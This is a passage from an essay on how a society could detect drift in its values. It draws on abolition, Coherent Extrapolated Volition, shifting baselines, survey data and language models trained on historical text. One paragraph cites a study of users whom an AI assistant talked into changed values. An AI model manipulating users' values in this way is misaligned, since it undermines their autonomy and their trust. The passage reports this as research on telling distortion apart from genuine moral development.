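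Another reply looks for grounds to condemn slavery within the slaveholders' own values. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, observes that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms that "fail their own moral terms". A planter who declared that all men are born free already had a reason to reject slavery. The method of reflective equilibrium would use that reason. A person following it goes back and forth between general principles and judgements about particular cases, revising either until they fit together. But the planter could also make them fit without giving up slavery, by deciding that the principle applied only to white men.

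Judging by Vt avoids the false alarm, since almost everyone now approves of abolition. But what happened to Bob is also acceptable when judged by Vt. If later approval is enough, any change that converts people thoroughly will pass, and the detector will miss the cases in which drift has gone furthest.

If slavery was wrong whatever anyone thought of it, using moral truth as the standard would give the right verdict, but nobody can observe moral truth directly. Defenders of slavery also claimed to have it on their side, and opponents had to answer them with argument and evidence. People who believe in moral truth therefore still have to look for it by reflecting, which in practice leads to the same inquiry as ideal reflection. Their belief does affect what reflection is for. If there is an independent truth, some ways of reflecting are more likely to find it than others, whereas if there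 is none, the choice of method helps to determine the answer.

One could also accept that the alarm would have sounded and deny that this is a fault. Abolition was a large departure from V0, and a monitor that missed it would have been of little use. The harm would have come from the government treating the alarm as proof that the change was wrong. On this view, V0 can still be used to detect change, but somebody has to judge the change by some other standard, and in 1800 the judges would probably have been slaveholders.

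### Extrapolating what people want

These difficulties make idealised values attractive. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed them as the initial goal for a very powerful AI. He gave the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this his volition, as distinct from his decision to ask for box A. For humanity, he proposed working out what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. The AI would act only where the resulting wishes agreed.

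He designed the proposal with moral growth in mind. His example was slavery, which people once regarded as normal and harmless. He wanted the extrapolation to reach far enough to show which present practices will horrify us later. His candidates included keeping chimpanzees in cages and sending children to school.

The proposal gives a fairly good answer to the abolition objection where slaveholders were mistaken or deceiving themselves. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says Steve must be stopped because he hurts people. Fred actually hates Steve, but he also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and with less hatred he would be horrified at his plan. A planter who said that slavery was good for the people he enslaved was making a factual claim that better information could refute, and he might have been hiding his motives from himself. But a planter who knew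 exactly what slavery did to people and did not care was not making this kind of mistake. Whether ideal reflection would have changed his mind depends on what else he valued and how the procedure treated those values.

Yudkowsky offered three rough measures of how far to trust an extrapolation. Spread is how unpredictable the result is. Muddle is how much a person's wishes contradict one another, as when he would complain whether or not he got a banana. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as he is now. At short distance, he would readily agree once he heard the explanation. At medium distance, he would need long education and argument before the conclusion seemed obvious. At long distance, he would find it incomprehensible.

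Abolition was probably at medium distance for many slaveholders, which shows that the measure is awkward to use. Yudkowsky warned that people helping a friend should not extrapolate past the point where the friend would readily agree, and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow a person's volition while that person protests. The advice is sound for politicians, but an institute that followed it in 1800 could not have told slaveholders that they would reject slavery on reflection, because most of them would have protested.

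Yudkowsky also thought that an extrapolation should require less agreement to rule out a narrow range of bad futures than to steer towards a particular good one. For example, if our distant future selves would probably prize cheesecake for reasons we cannot understand, that may not justify filling our lives with it, but it is probably a reason not to let anyone destroy the cheesecake that exists. He changed his mind about parts of the essay within two days and moved these rules out of the core design. The asymmetry still suits a detector, which has to recognise losses but not design a future.

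Even if everyone has a single set of ideal values, those values are hard to observe. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways to find a person's "true reward function", and doubt both. Researchers could try to infer it from the person's biased and inconsistent behaviour, but earlier work has shown that people's biases cannot, in general, be learned from what they do. Alternatively, the person could give opinions in ideal conditions, but the philosopher Roderick Firth thought that an ideal observer would have to be omniscient, and no panel of citizens can meet that standard.

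### Whether reflection has one answer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds it natural to say that what is valuable for a person is whatever that person would value after being idealised. But people can be idealised in many different ways, and he doubts that anything makes one of them the right one.

Measuring against the values people would hold with full information has three problems, even though it seems the most neutral starting point. First, people may end up with different values depending on the order in which they learn things. Second, full information leaves conflicts between values unresolved. A person who knows every fact about companionship and convenience may still not know how to weigh them. Third, a being that knew everything might be so unlike us that we would have little reason to trust it. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal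 world is full of tiny mirrored machines computing something it cannot explain to him. He would consider a world of happy puppies a safer choice.

He also imagines a novel that contains no falsehoods or logical errors but regularly turns altruists into egoists. An altruist who hears about it has to decide whether ideal reflection includes reading it, knowing that they would see the book as brainwashing before reading it and as insight afterwards. One possible test for manipulation is whether the same method could have persuaded people of any message, as a drug or a gifted demagogue might. But people also become attached to whichever town they grew up in, and few regard that as manipulation. By this test the novel isn't manipulative, because its effect depends on what it contains.

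People could choose the procedure by their present attitudes to reflection, but those attitudes conflict too, and relying on them would put them beyond criticism. People could instead choose a procedure they would endorse after going through it. Carlsmith considers that test far too easy to pass, because anyone who can brainwash a person can also make that person grateful for it.

The definition of value drift depends on what people would endorse on informed reflection. If early and later generations both reflected well and still disagreed, the same change could count as drift from one starting point and as progress from the other, so the definition would not settle which it was.

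Carlsmith does not conclude that idealisation is useless. Different procedures may converge, and even if they do not, he expects nearly all his plausible idealised selves to agree that spending his resources on eating bricks or torturing cats would be a mistake.

### Where the standards agree

A detector can use this limited agreement by judging each change against several standards and reporting where they differ. Suppose the society in the first example had moved from (10, 4) to (6, 3), losing convenience as well as companionship. The total would fall from 8.2 to 5.1 under V0 and from 5.8 to 3.9 under Vt. It would also fall under any other weights, as long as none was negative, so the detector could give a warning without first deciding which generation's values to use.

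Abolition would have counted as a loss under the slaveholders' V0, but as a gain under the values of enslaved people and most plausible idealisations of the slaveholders. A rule that raised an alarm only when all the standards agreed would have raised none. It would also have raised no alarm about companionship and convenience, which may or may not be the right answer. Like the ParetoUD standard, this rule avoids one sort of error by often recommending nothing.

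The rule has a more serious weakness in cases like Bob's, because people whom an influence has already converted can veto the alarm. One response is to give Vt less weight when there is independent evidence of how the conversion happened. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, distinguishes distorted values from genuinely developed ones partly by whether users later say that the assistant talked them into something. This test can identify people who come to regret the change, but it would miss anyone converted so completely that they never say this.

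In one of Bostrom's scenarios, competition replaces conscious minds with unconscious modules, leaving nobody to hold Vt, so no later approval could weigh against a judgement based on V0. In the other, a world of endless drudgery, the workers would still have opinions, but selection might have favoured those who liked the work, so their approval would be weak evidence that nothing had been lost.

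## Why people miss gradual change and also imagine decline

People can't judge a change until somebody notices it. Most people rely on memory and general impressions, which can hide a real loss or suggest one that never happened.

### Shifting baselines

In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of scientists in his field treated the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measured losses from there. As stocks shrank, each new generation started from a lower level, so nobody saw the full decline. Researchers call this a shifting baseline.

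Baselines can also shift within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) found this for the weather in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016, and picked out those with words about the weather. For each county and week of the year, they used the average temperature of 1981–1990 as a reference, then estimated how unusual temperatures over the previous 15 years affected the number of weather tweets.

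People tweeted more about the weather when it was unusually cold at cold times of year or unusually hot in hot, humid conditions. But once a county had been 3°C colder than its reference for more than five years in a row, the cold no longer prompted extra tweets. The extra tweets about heat faded even faster, though that estimate was less precise. The results are consistent with people judging the weather against that of two to eight years earlier, giving the most weight to the weather two to four years earlier.

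People might have stopped commenting because they had adapted. To check, the researchers measured the emotional tone of tweets that did not mention the weather. These tweets were more negative in extreme temperatures, even after five to ten years of exposure, so the conditions still made people feel worse although they had stopped remarking on them.

A moving baseline limits how large a steady decline can look. Suppose something falls by *r* each year, and people compare the present with an average of recent years centred *k* years ago. The gap they perceive is *r* × *k*, however long the decline has lasted. If *k* is 4 and the fall is 0.1 points a year, the gap is 0.4 points after ten years and still 0.4 after a hundred, when the real loss is 10 points. If the measure also varies randomly by about 1 point from year to year, the decline would never stand out. A faster decline would produce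 a larger gap, so people who judge this way can sense how fast something is falling but not the total loss.

Moore and colleagues found much the same when they applied their baseline to 40 simulations of the American climate under high emissions. Temperatures rose far above the 1981–2010 average, but only slightly above what people would have come to expect. On average, the weather would have seemed colder than normal in 26 per cent of years.

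A moving baseline can also cause false alarms. Climate Central (2019) applied one to the winter of 2018–19 and concluded that people in 159 of 239 American locations perceived more cold weeks than there were. It apparently calculated this from temperature records, without surveying residents.

Tweets record what people thought worth mentioning, which is only part of what they noticed. Moore and colleagues also warned that people may find it harder to get used to storms, droughts and floods than to average temperatures. Unlike changes in the weather, changes in values often have supporters and opponents who remind everyone how things used to be. A society is unlikely to overlook a change in its marriage laws, for example. But few people campaign about a slow fall in the hours that friends spend together, so the comparison with weather fits better there.

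### Wanting what one can get

People who notice a loss may stop minding it. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for wants that people unknowingly adjust to what is available. The fox in the fable cannot reach the grapes, so he decides they are sour. Elster distinguished this from a Stoic's deliberate effort to want less.

The economist Amartya Sen saw that such adjustment makes contentment a poor measure of how well people live. One of his examples was a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Widowers complained of poor health far more often than widows did, although widows were generally more deprived. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described malnourished women in rural Andhra Pradesh who had no reliable clean water. They did not consider their conditions unhealthy until they learned from a government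 programme what they were missing.

In the earlier example of companionship and convenience, people gave companionship less weight as they had less of it. If they did so because it had become hard to get, judging the change by their later values, Vt, would understate the loss.

Nussbaum's answer was to judge lives by a list of central capabilities, the things people are able to do and be, whether or not they ask for them. Critics worry that whoever writes the list may dismiss other people's real preferences as adaptations to their circumstances. A widow who said she was well might also have known she was ill but thought it useless to complain.

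One way to check whether people have stopped caring about something they lost is to give it back to some of them and see whether they take it. People who say they do not miss their friends, but seek them out as soon as they have a free evening, probably had not stopped caring. The test is less reliable for losses that last for generations, because people may need practice or company to enjoy what their grandparents enjoyed. Discontent does not prove loss, since Elster also described people who want things because they cannot have them.

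### The end-of-history illusion

People may also assume that their own values have finished changing. *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013) reports studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68, nearly all recruited through the website of a French television show. In the study of values, 2,717 people rated the importance of ten basic values, such as security, success and hedonism. They then rated the values again, either as they would have ten years earlier or as they expected to in ten years' time.

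The researchers compared the predictions of people at each age with the memories of people ten years older, so that both covered the same decade of life. The younger group predicted less change than the older group remembered. The difference shrank with age but remained among people over 50. Studies of personality (7,519 people) and of preferences such as favourite music and best friend (7,130 people) gave similar results.

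These results could mean that people underestimate future change, or that they exaggerate past change. Jarrett (2013), in *"The End of History Illusion" illusion*, objected that the studies relied on memory instead of data on actual change. The original paper did include an indirect check, using a separate survey of 3,808 Americans whose personalities researchers had measured twice, about ten years apart. The agreement between the two measurements was 0.52, on a scale where 1 would mean no change. Agreement between current and remembered personality was 0.51, and between current and predicted personality it was 0.65. People therefore seem to have remembered their past personalities accurately but predicted too little change.

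But the two surveys used different personality scales. Measuring someone twice adds random error, which would lower the agreement even if nobody had changed. The check also covered only personality, so it cannot show whether people remember their past values correctly.

Berreby reported a further objection from the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, that people can expect to change without being able to say how. Suppose somebody has a 30 per cent chance of changing each of five preferences. The best guess for each is "the same", so the person predicts no changes. Yet if the five are independent, the chance that at least one will change is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. This is a serious problem for the study of preferences, but it does not explain the result of a follow-up in which 1,163 people rated how much they had changed, or would change, "as a person". They too remembered more change in the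 past than they expected in the future.

Guo and Spina (2019), in *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, asked 82 British and 135 Chinese students about the same ten values. The British students remembered an average change of 1.61 points over the past ten years and expected 1.09 over the next ten. The Chinese students remembered 1.18 and expected 1.10, which was not a statistically significant difference. The two groups expected almost the same amount of change and differed only in how much they remembered. Most of the students were around 20, so they had been children ten years earlier and may have been right to expect less change in the next decade.

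*Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022) supports that reading for some traits. Its participants, aged 18 to 40, thought they had become more open and extraverted but did not expect either trait to increase further, which resembles how those traits usually change with age.

The illusion may not extend to beliefs about society. The psychologist Leaf Van Boven told SciTechDaily that people do not think this way about others. Someone who expects to keep the same values may still expect everyone else's to change. But people who expect their own values to stay the same have less reason to record them for later comparison.

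### The illusion of moral decline

People tend to think that others are becoming less moral. Mastroianni and Gilbert (2023), in *The illusion of moral decline*, gathered 177 survey questions that pollsters had asked 220,772 Americans between 1949 and 2019 about whether other people's morality had changed. On 84 per cent of the questions, most people said that it had got worse. The same was true of 86 per cent of the 58 questions asked of 354,120 people in 59 other countries.

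Researchers asked Americans to rate how "kind, honest, nice, and good" people were in different years, on a scale from 1 to 7. In one sample of 698 people, the average rating was 4.91 for 2000, 4.76 for 2010 and 4.39 for 2020.

To find out whether behaviour had got worse, Mastroianni and Gilbert looked at 107 questions about the present that pollsters had repeated at least ten years apart. The surveys had about 4.5 million American respondents between 1965 and 2020. Some questions were about general helpfulness, but most were about specific behaviour, such as letting a stranger go ahead in a queue. On average, the year of the survey explained less than 0.3 per cent of the variation in answers, and the researchers concluded that little had changed.

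"The Illusion of Moral Decline" suggests that two ordinary biases produce the illusion. People hear more bad news than good about strangers, which makes the present look bad, and bad memories fade faster than good ones, which makes the past look better. If so, the illusion should weaken when people judge those they know well or times before they were born. In a study of 283 people, participants thought their acquaintances had become more moral since 2005. In another study, 387 people rated how moral people were at different times. The average rating was 4.27 for the present, 4.96 for the year participants turned 20 and 5.13 for the year they were born. It was 5.14 for 20 years before their birth and 5.05 for 40 years before, so they saw no decline before they were born.

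Transparent Replications' *Report #10* (2024) repeated the last study with 533 people and found the same pattern. This is good evidence that people perceive a moral decline starting around their own birth, but it does not test whether morality has declined.

Astral Codex Ten's *Is There An Illusion Of Moral Decline?* disputes the claim that morality has not declined. Most of the repeated survey questions cover only about 2000 to 2015. The one dating back to the 1960s asks whether people are afraid to walk alone at night near home, and the answers barely changed (34 and 37 per cent) while the violent crime rate rose to about 2.5 times its earlier level. Another question counted as stable shows that the share of Americans who find other people trustworthy fell from about 45 to 30 per cent in roughly fifty years.

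Astral Codex Ten was unsure how to read the statistics, but a short calculation supports its suspicion. When a share *p* of people answer yes, the variance of individual answers is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.234 at the midpoint of 37.5 per cent. If interviews are spread evenly over the period, a steady change of size *D* contributes *D*²/12 to that variance. For a fall of 15 percentage points, this is 0.15² ÷ 12, or about 0.0019. The year therefore explains only 0.8 per cent of the variation, even though the share of trusting people has fallen by a third. By the same formula, answers to an evenly divided yes-or-no question could shift by about nine points while the year explained only 0.3 per cent of the variation.

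So the measure that Mastroianni and Gilbert used could miss a change that most people would consider large. This does not show that morality declined. Falling trust may result from pessimism about other people, and cooperation in a standard laboratory game rose between 1956 and 2017.

Astral Codex Ten also explains the perceived decline differently. Each generation may absorb the morality of its childhood and then correctly observe that later generations do not live by it. None of the American questions it counted as objective indicators concerned sex, religion, patriotism or hard work, which were a large part of morality for many people born in 1940. If so, their alarm is accurate by V0, but it shows value drift only if they would still reject the change on informed reflection.

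Both this explanation and the memory explanation fit a decline that starts at birth. Astral Codex Ten argued that the slightly lower rating for 40 years before birth favoured its own account. Transparent Replications found a dip of about the same size, but it was not statistically significant in either study. The ratings of acquaintances are harder to explain on Astral Codex Ten's account, since acquaintances have presumably absorbed newer standards too.

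Whichever explanation is right, general reports of decline are poor signals of actual decline. The share of Americans who reported moral decline did not vary significantly by survey year between 1949 and 2019. Unless morality fell at a constant pace throughout, the reports did not track changes in it.

### Concepts that widen as their instances grow rare

People can also think that a problem persists because they have begun to count milder cases. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 Harvard students 1,000 dots each, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each dot was blue. For some students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50 to 6 per cent. Those students began to call dots blue that they had earlier called not blue, while the students whose mix of dots stayed the same did not.

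The researchers ran variations of the experiment with 22 to 91 students in each. Neither warning students that blue dots would become rarer nor instructing them to be consistent prevented the effect. Adding a $10 prize for the most consistent students to this instruction reduced it by only about 30 per cent. When blue dots became more common, students' concept of blue narrowed, and they stopped calling some ambiguous dots blue.

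The effect also appeared in moral judgement. Eighty-four students played members of an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 research proposals. As clearly unethical proposals fell from a third of the total to about 4 per cent, students became more likely to reject ambiguous ones. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching.

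These were small samples from one university, and FORRT, which promotes open and reproducible research, lists a call for collaborators on a new replication. Other researchers regularly find the opposite effect when people search for rare objects. *No evidence of attentional prioritization for threatening targets in visual search* (2024), for example, found that people missed rare targets more often than common ones, whether or not the targets were threatening. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021) compared the two effects directly. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025) explains that which effect appears can depend on whether people learn after each judgement if they were right.

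Nobody tells a society whether its latest judgement of cruelty or dishonesty was correct, so it is closer to Levari's students, who received no feedback. But a society has laws, written definitions and old cases to compare with new ones, and its members argue about what counts as cruel or dishonest and may widen a concept on purpose. If serious assaults become rare and people turn their attention to bullying, they may be right that bullying matters but wrong that violence is increasing.

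People can miss a decline when their concept of the problem narrows. If lying became more common in public life, people might stop counting the smaller lies, and their estimate of the total would rise too slowly.

### How much calm and dismay can tell us

Moving baselines and changing concepts can cause either error, but the table lists them where they seem most likely to matter.

| | People think values are being lost | People think nothing is being lost |
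|---|---|---|
| **Drift** | Correct alarm | Missed alarm: baselines move with the loss, or people stop wanting what they cannot get |
| **No drift** | False alarm: the past looks better than it was, or concepts widen as problems become rare | Justified calm |

The end-of-history illusion does not belong in either error cell, because it concerns what people expect of themselves in future.

Public opinion is a useful alarm only if people report decline much more often when there is drift than when there is none. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that ten decades in a hundred contain real drift. Suppose also that most people report decline in 90 per cent of those decades and in 85 per cent of the others. These figures are invented, but they reflect how common such reports are. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a decade contains real drift rises only from 10 to 10.5 per cent if most people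 report decline, and falls to 6.9 per cent if they don't.

A society can also make both errors at once about different values. Its members might wrongly believe that people have become less honest, while failing to notice that they see less of their own friends.

People seem to judge change better when the question is more specific. In the polls that Mastroianni and Gilbert collected, most people saw decline when asked about morality in general, but 59 per cent of Americans said that the treatment of African Americans had improved. Only 50 per cent said the same about the treatment of gay people, which Astral Codex Ten found baffling given how much that treatment had improved.

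## Surveys and records of values and wellbeing

People's general opinions about moral decline hardly varied over seventy years, so they do not show when anything changed. Narrower questions are more informative if researchers ask them in the same words for decades. Researchers have asked such questions about values since the early 1980s, and have recently begun a large study of wellbeing that follows the same people from year to year.

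### The World Values Survey

Every few years, researchers on the World Values Survey interview a new sample of adults in each participating country about religion, family, work, politics and morality. The first seven waves of interviews, between 1981 and 2022, covered about 450,000 people in 105 countries. The eighth wave began in January 2024, and the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey* page gives 2026 as its planned end.

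Each wave of the survey has new respondents, so it can show that a country's values changed but not whether individuals changed their minds or younger people with different views replaced older people who died. Comparing people born in the same decade across several waves gives a partial answer.

The combined data file contains 1,011 questions, but most appear in only a minority of the seven waves. About forty questions on values appear in all of them. Anything that nobody thought to ask about in 1981 has no long record, and people in 2060 will probably wish we had asked about something we are ignoring now. New questions help only future comparisons, and dropping old ones to make room for them ends a series. The European Values Study's *Survey 2026* outline describes one compromise, in which the organisers keep their traditional framework and add a second one based on current debate about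 what the European Union stands for.

One World Values Survey question bears directly on Bostrom's concern. Interviewers list changes that might happen in the near future, including more emphasis on technology, and ask whether each would be good, bad or neither. IHSN's *World Values Survey 2005-2009, Wave 5* (2021), an entry in a catalogue of survey data, lists the question in a file for 54 countries. IHSN's *World Values Survey* (2024) lists it again for the Netherlands in 2022. VoxDash's *Future changes* reports that in the second wave, in the early 1990s, 80 per cent said more emphasis on technology would be good, 12 per cent said neither and 8 per cent said bad.

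Those percentages come from 21,784 people, so the sampling error is less than one percentage point. A change in which countries take part could have a much larger effect. If 80 per cent of people approve of more technology in the first ten countries, and 60 per cent approve in ten that join later, the overall figure falls to 70 per cent although nobody has changed their mind.

Even a perfect measurement would show only whether people welcome more technology. They might welcome it because it serves what they value, or because they hold the Panglossian view and assume it will. A fall in the share of people who welcome it would be just as hard to interpret, since people might have noticed a loss or might think they already have enough technology. The answers would be more useful alongside a record of what technology had done to the things people care about.

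### Values that moved apart

Among the 76 countries with at least two waves of interviews, the spread between countries' average answers tended to grow between 1981 and 2022 on 27 of the 40 long-running questions about values. The spread grew by 141 per cent for whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61 per cent for euthanasia and 42 per cent for whether obedience is an important quality in children.

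Between each country's first and latest surveys, the share of people who chose obedience as an important quality for children to learn fell from 39 to 18 per cent in Australia and rose from 32 to 49 per cent in Pakistan.

Values also moved apart among the 33 countries with interviews in all of the 1990s, 2000s and 2010s, mainly between the 1990s and the 2000s, so new countries joining the survey were not the only reason the spread widened.

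This is some evidence against Hanson's claim that the world is merging into something close to a single culture, because people in different parts of the world have become less alike in their answers to these questions. But countries in the same region have become more alike, which fits a world of a few large regional cultures. Hanson was also writing mainly about elites and comparing the present with 1700, and the general public's answers to forty questions since 1981 cannot settle what happened over three centuries.

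Societies with similar income growth can change their values by different amounts. Between 2000 and about 2021, income per person roughly doubled in both Canada and Hong Kong, from about $25,000 to about $50,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average view that homosexuality is justifiable rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada, but only from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong. Such differences can help with detection. If two countries adopt the same technology and only one changes its values, the other is a rough comparison for what might have happened without that change. The comparison between Canada and Hong Kong is very rough because Hong Kong had passed from British to Chinese rule in 1997.

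*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) reports a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies about 150 everyday norms. The norms have become more permissive, and whether that is a loss or a gain again depends on the reference standard.

### Whether a question keeps its meaning

Comparing answers over time assumes that a question measures the same thing each time. Statisticians call this property measurement invariance. Suppose researchers use several questions to measure tolerance. A standard model of the answer to each question is

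*x* = *τ* + *λη* + *ε*,

where *η* is the person's tolerance, *λ* is how strongly the question reflects it, *τ* is the answer to expect from somebody whose tolerance is zero, and *ε* is everything else that affects the answer. To compare the average tolerance of two groups, researchers need *λ* and *τ* to be the same in both. If *τ* rises by 0.3 because a word in the question has become less offensive, the average answer rises by 0.3 although nobody has become more tolerant.

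When a survey measures tolerance with several questions, researchers can often detect that one question has changed in meaning, because the answers to it shift while the answers to the others don't. But if all the questions change in meaning together, the data will look exactly like a real change in tolerance.

Researchers disagree about whether the World Values Survey passes such tests. In 2016 the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods concluded that its main scales of values were not comparable across most countries. Christian Welzel, who devised one of those scales, and several colleagues replied in 2021 that the tests were too strict. They argued that questions can fail merely because nearly everyone in a country answers near one end of the scale, and that it matters more that a country's average score is related to other things, such as democracy, in the way theory predicts.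 Bart Meuleman and colleagues answered in 2023 that suitable statistical methods can deal with answers near the end of a scale, and that a correlation with democracy is hard to interpret unless the scores are comparable.

For detecting drift, Meuleman's side has the stronger argument. A scale could still predict which countries are democracies even if the meaning of its questions had shifted enough to hide a slow change in one country's values, or to make one appear where there was none.

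Comparing a country's survey answers over time avoids the problem of translation, but words also change meaning within a language. If 90 per cent of people said in both 1980 and 2020 that family was very important to them, they could have been thinking of a three-generation household in 1980 and of relatives who keep in touch by group chat in 2020.

The political scientist Gary King and colleagues proposed a partial remedy in 2004. Interviewers describe several fictional people and ask respondents to rate them on the scale they use for themselves. In one of their studies, Chinese respondents rated their own say in government higher than Mexican respondents did, but they also gave higher ratings to the same fictional people. After King and colleagues adjusted for this, the Mexican respondents had the higher ratings of their own say in government.

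Researchers could ask people in 2060 to rate the fictional people described in a 2026 survey. If their ratings differed from the 2026 ratings, the standard would have changed, much as Levari's students began to call purple dots blue. The descriptions would become dated, so this would work better for stories about loneliness or cruelty than for stories that depend on current technology.

### Judging the past from its texts

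No survey recorded what people valued in 1800. Atari and Henrich (2023) proposed that psychologists use computer analysis of old texts to measure how minds and cultures changed.

The simplest method is to count words. Pelin and Selin Kesebir (2012) tracked 50 words for virtues, such as "honesty" and "patience", in American books of the twentieth century, and found that 74 per cent of them became less common. Melissa Wheeler and colleagues (2019) tracked 304 moral terms in English-language books from 1900 to 2007. They found that general moral words such as "good" and "evil" became much rarer until about 1980 and then recovered sharply, so someone who stopped counting in 1980 would have wrongly concluded that moral language was dying out. Words about harm and care also became more common after 1980.

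A word can become rarer because people have stopped caring about what it describes, or because they take it for granted. It can also become rarer because the mix of books has changed. Suppose novels and sermons use "honesty" 100 times per million words and scientific books use it 10 times. If scientific books grow from 20 to 50 per cent of the text, the overall rate falls from 82 to 55, a drop of about a third, even though neither group of books uses the word less often.

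In *Large Language Models based on historical text could offer informative tools*, Varnum, Baumard and colleagues (2024) suggested the more ambitious method of training a language model on the writing of one period and then giving it psychological surveys and experiments. According to Popular Science's *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*, they thought answers from these "faux individuals" could in principle reflect the psychology of past societies. If that worked, it would supply a missing V0, the values from the start of the period. It might also indicate how people in 1900 would have judged things that did not yet exist.

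But the dead cannot correct the model, and most of them never published anything. A model of a slaveholding society would learn mainly from people who could read, write and find a publisher, so it would repeat the error of the imaginary institute that took its V0 from slaveholders. Varnum discussed possible corrections with Scientific American, including extra training, weighting some answers more than others, and checking the results against other historical evidence, and he expected this to be a real challenge. Giving more weight to underrepresented people helps if the collection contains some of their writing, but it cannot recover the opinions of people who left none.

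Modern knowledge can also leak into the answers. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) tried to make present-day models write in the style of the past. Giving a model examples of old prose did not produce the right style. Further training on such prose produced imitations that fooled an automated judge, but human readers could still distinguish them from real historical text. The researchers tentatively concluded that a model may have to learn from period text from the beginning. They were testing style, and a model might write in the style of 1900 but keep the moral views of 2025.

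Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, took two sizes of Llama 3, a modern model from Meta, and trained each further on the texts of a single century. They did this for every century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, producing 18 models, and then used 5,104 questions to place each model on 19 dimensions of morality, values and worldview. They also analysed the texts separately and found some plausible patterns. For example, religion peaked in the sixteenth century, during the Reformation, and declined steeply after the seventeenth.

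The models were less convincing. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their tests suggest the models have a limited ability to reflect historical trends in values, probably in part because Llama 3 was trained on modern text before it was trained on their collection. The collection is also narrow, with nearly all of the documents in English and legal texts making up almost 70 per cent of it, judging by the reported counts and average lengths. An apparent change in values between centuries could therefore partly reflect a change in the type of document, from pamphlets to court judgments.

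*ProgressGym* is meant for training AI systems to keep up with moral change, and two of its three tests reward a system for coming close to the values of later centuries. Qiu and colleagues call this a "measure of progress". It judges by Vt, the values at the later date, so any completed drift would count as progress. The simplest method of extrapolating past trends never gave the best score, which is a caution for anyone who wants to forecast values, although Qiu and colleagues describe all these results as exploratory.

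### Wellbeing and national income

A civilisation also needs to measure how people are living. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) reported the first results of a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries. Participants gave answers from 0 to 10 to twelve questions, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. National averages ranged from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia.

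People in richer countries tended to report more financial security and a better life overall, but less meaning, worse relationships and less concern for others. According to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, the combined score was slightly lower in countries with higher GDP per person.

This is roughly what Bostrom's scenario would look like from outside, but the evidence for it is weak. A comparison of rich and poor countries in one year does not show that people in any country found less meaning in life as it grew richer, and VanderWeele and colleagues say they are not claiming that GDP lowers meaning. They think much of the pattern may come from the decline of religion in rich countries, but accept that their data cannot settle this. Across the 22 countries, people who attended religious services more than once a week averaged 7.67 for flourishing, compared with 6.86 for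 people who never attended.

People in different countries may also use the numbers on a scale differently, and VanderWeele and colleagues warn readers not to treat the averages as rankings. They checked whether Japan scored low because Japanese respondents prefer the middle of a scale. Japan also scored low on questions with only two answers, so that preference cannot fully explain its low scores.

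The choice of question can greatly change the result. *Global Trends of Mean and Inequality in Multidimensional Wellbeing* (Shiba, Cowden and colleagues, 2022) used data on 1.2 million people in 162 countries from 2009 to 2019. Indonesia came 10th on a broad measure of flourishing but 89th on Cantril's ladder, a single question in which people place themselves on a ladder from the worst possible life for them to the best. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder* (2026) suggests that asking people how satisfied they are with life comes closer to the broad measure. A government that watched only the ladder could easily overlook a decline in meaning or friendship.

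The most worrying result is that flourishing was flat between the ages of 18 and 49 and rose after that. Earlier research had usually found that young adults and old people were both more satisfied with life than the middle-aged. VanderWeele and colleagues think that young people really are doing worse than they used to. A single survey cannot show whether this generation will recover as it ages or stay less happy throughout life, because that requires interviewing the same people repeatedly.

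### People who change the scale

Repeated answers can mislead if people change what the numbers mean to them. Cantril's ladder almost invites this, since each person decides what the best and worst possible lives would be. Suppose that somebody's life has quality *h*, and that the worst and best lives they can imagine have qualities *L* and *U*. Their answer will be about

10 × (*h* − *L*) ÷ (*U* − *L*).

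In this invented example, *L* stays at zero.

| | Quality of life | Best life imaginable | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 100 | 6 |
| Life improves and people expect more | 72 | 120 | 6 |
| Life gets worse and people expect less | 45 | 75 | 6 |

The last row is the dangerous one for a detector, because quality of life has fallen by a quarter and the answer has not changed. This resembles Elster's adaptive preferences, but the people in this row may want a better life as much as ever and have only forgotten how good life could be.

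In *Is it possible to raise national happiness?*, the economists Alberto Prati and Claudia Senik looked for this sort of rescaling in old American surveys that asked people to rate both their present life and their life some years earlier. For example, if the average rating is 6.5 in both 1965 and 1970, but people in 1970 rate their lives in 1965 at only 6, then life has improved by half a point on the 1970 scale. After correcting for such shifts, Prati and Senik found that Americans' wellbeing had risen substantially between the 1950s and the early 2000s, although the uncorrected ratings had barely changed. They suggested that rescaling could also explain why Ukrainians reported about the same satisfaction with life during the war as before it.

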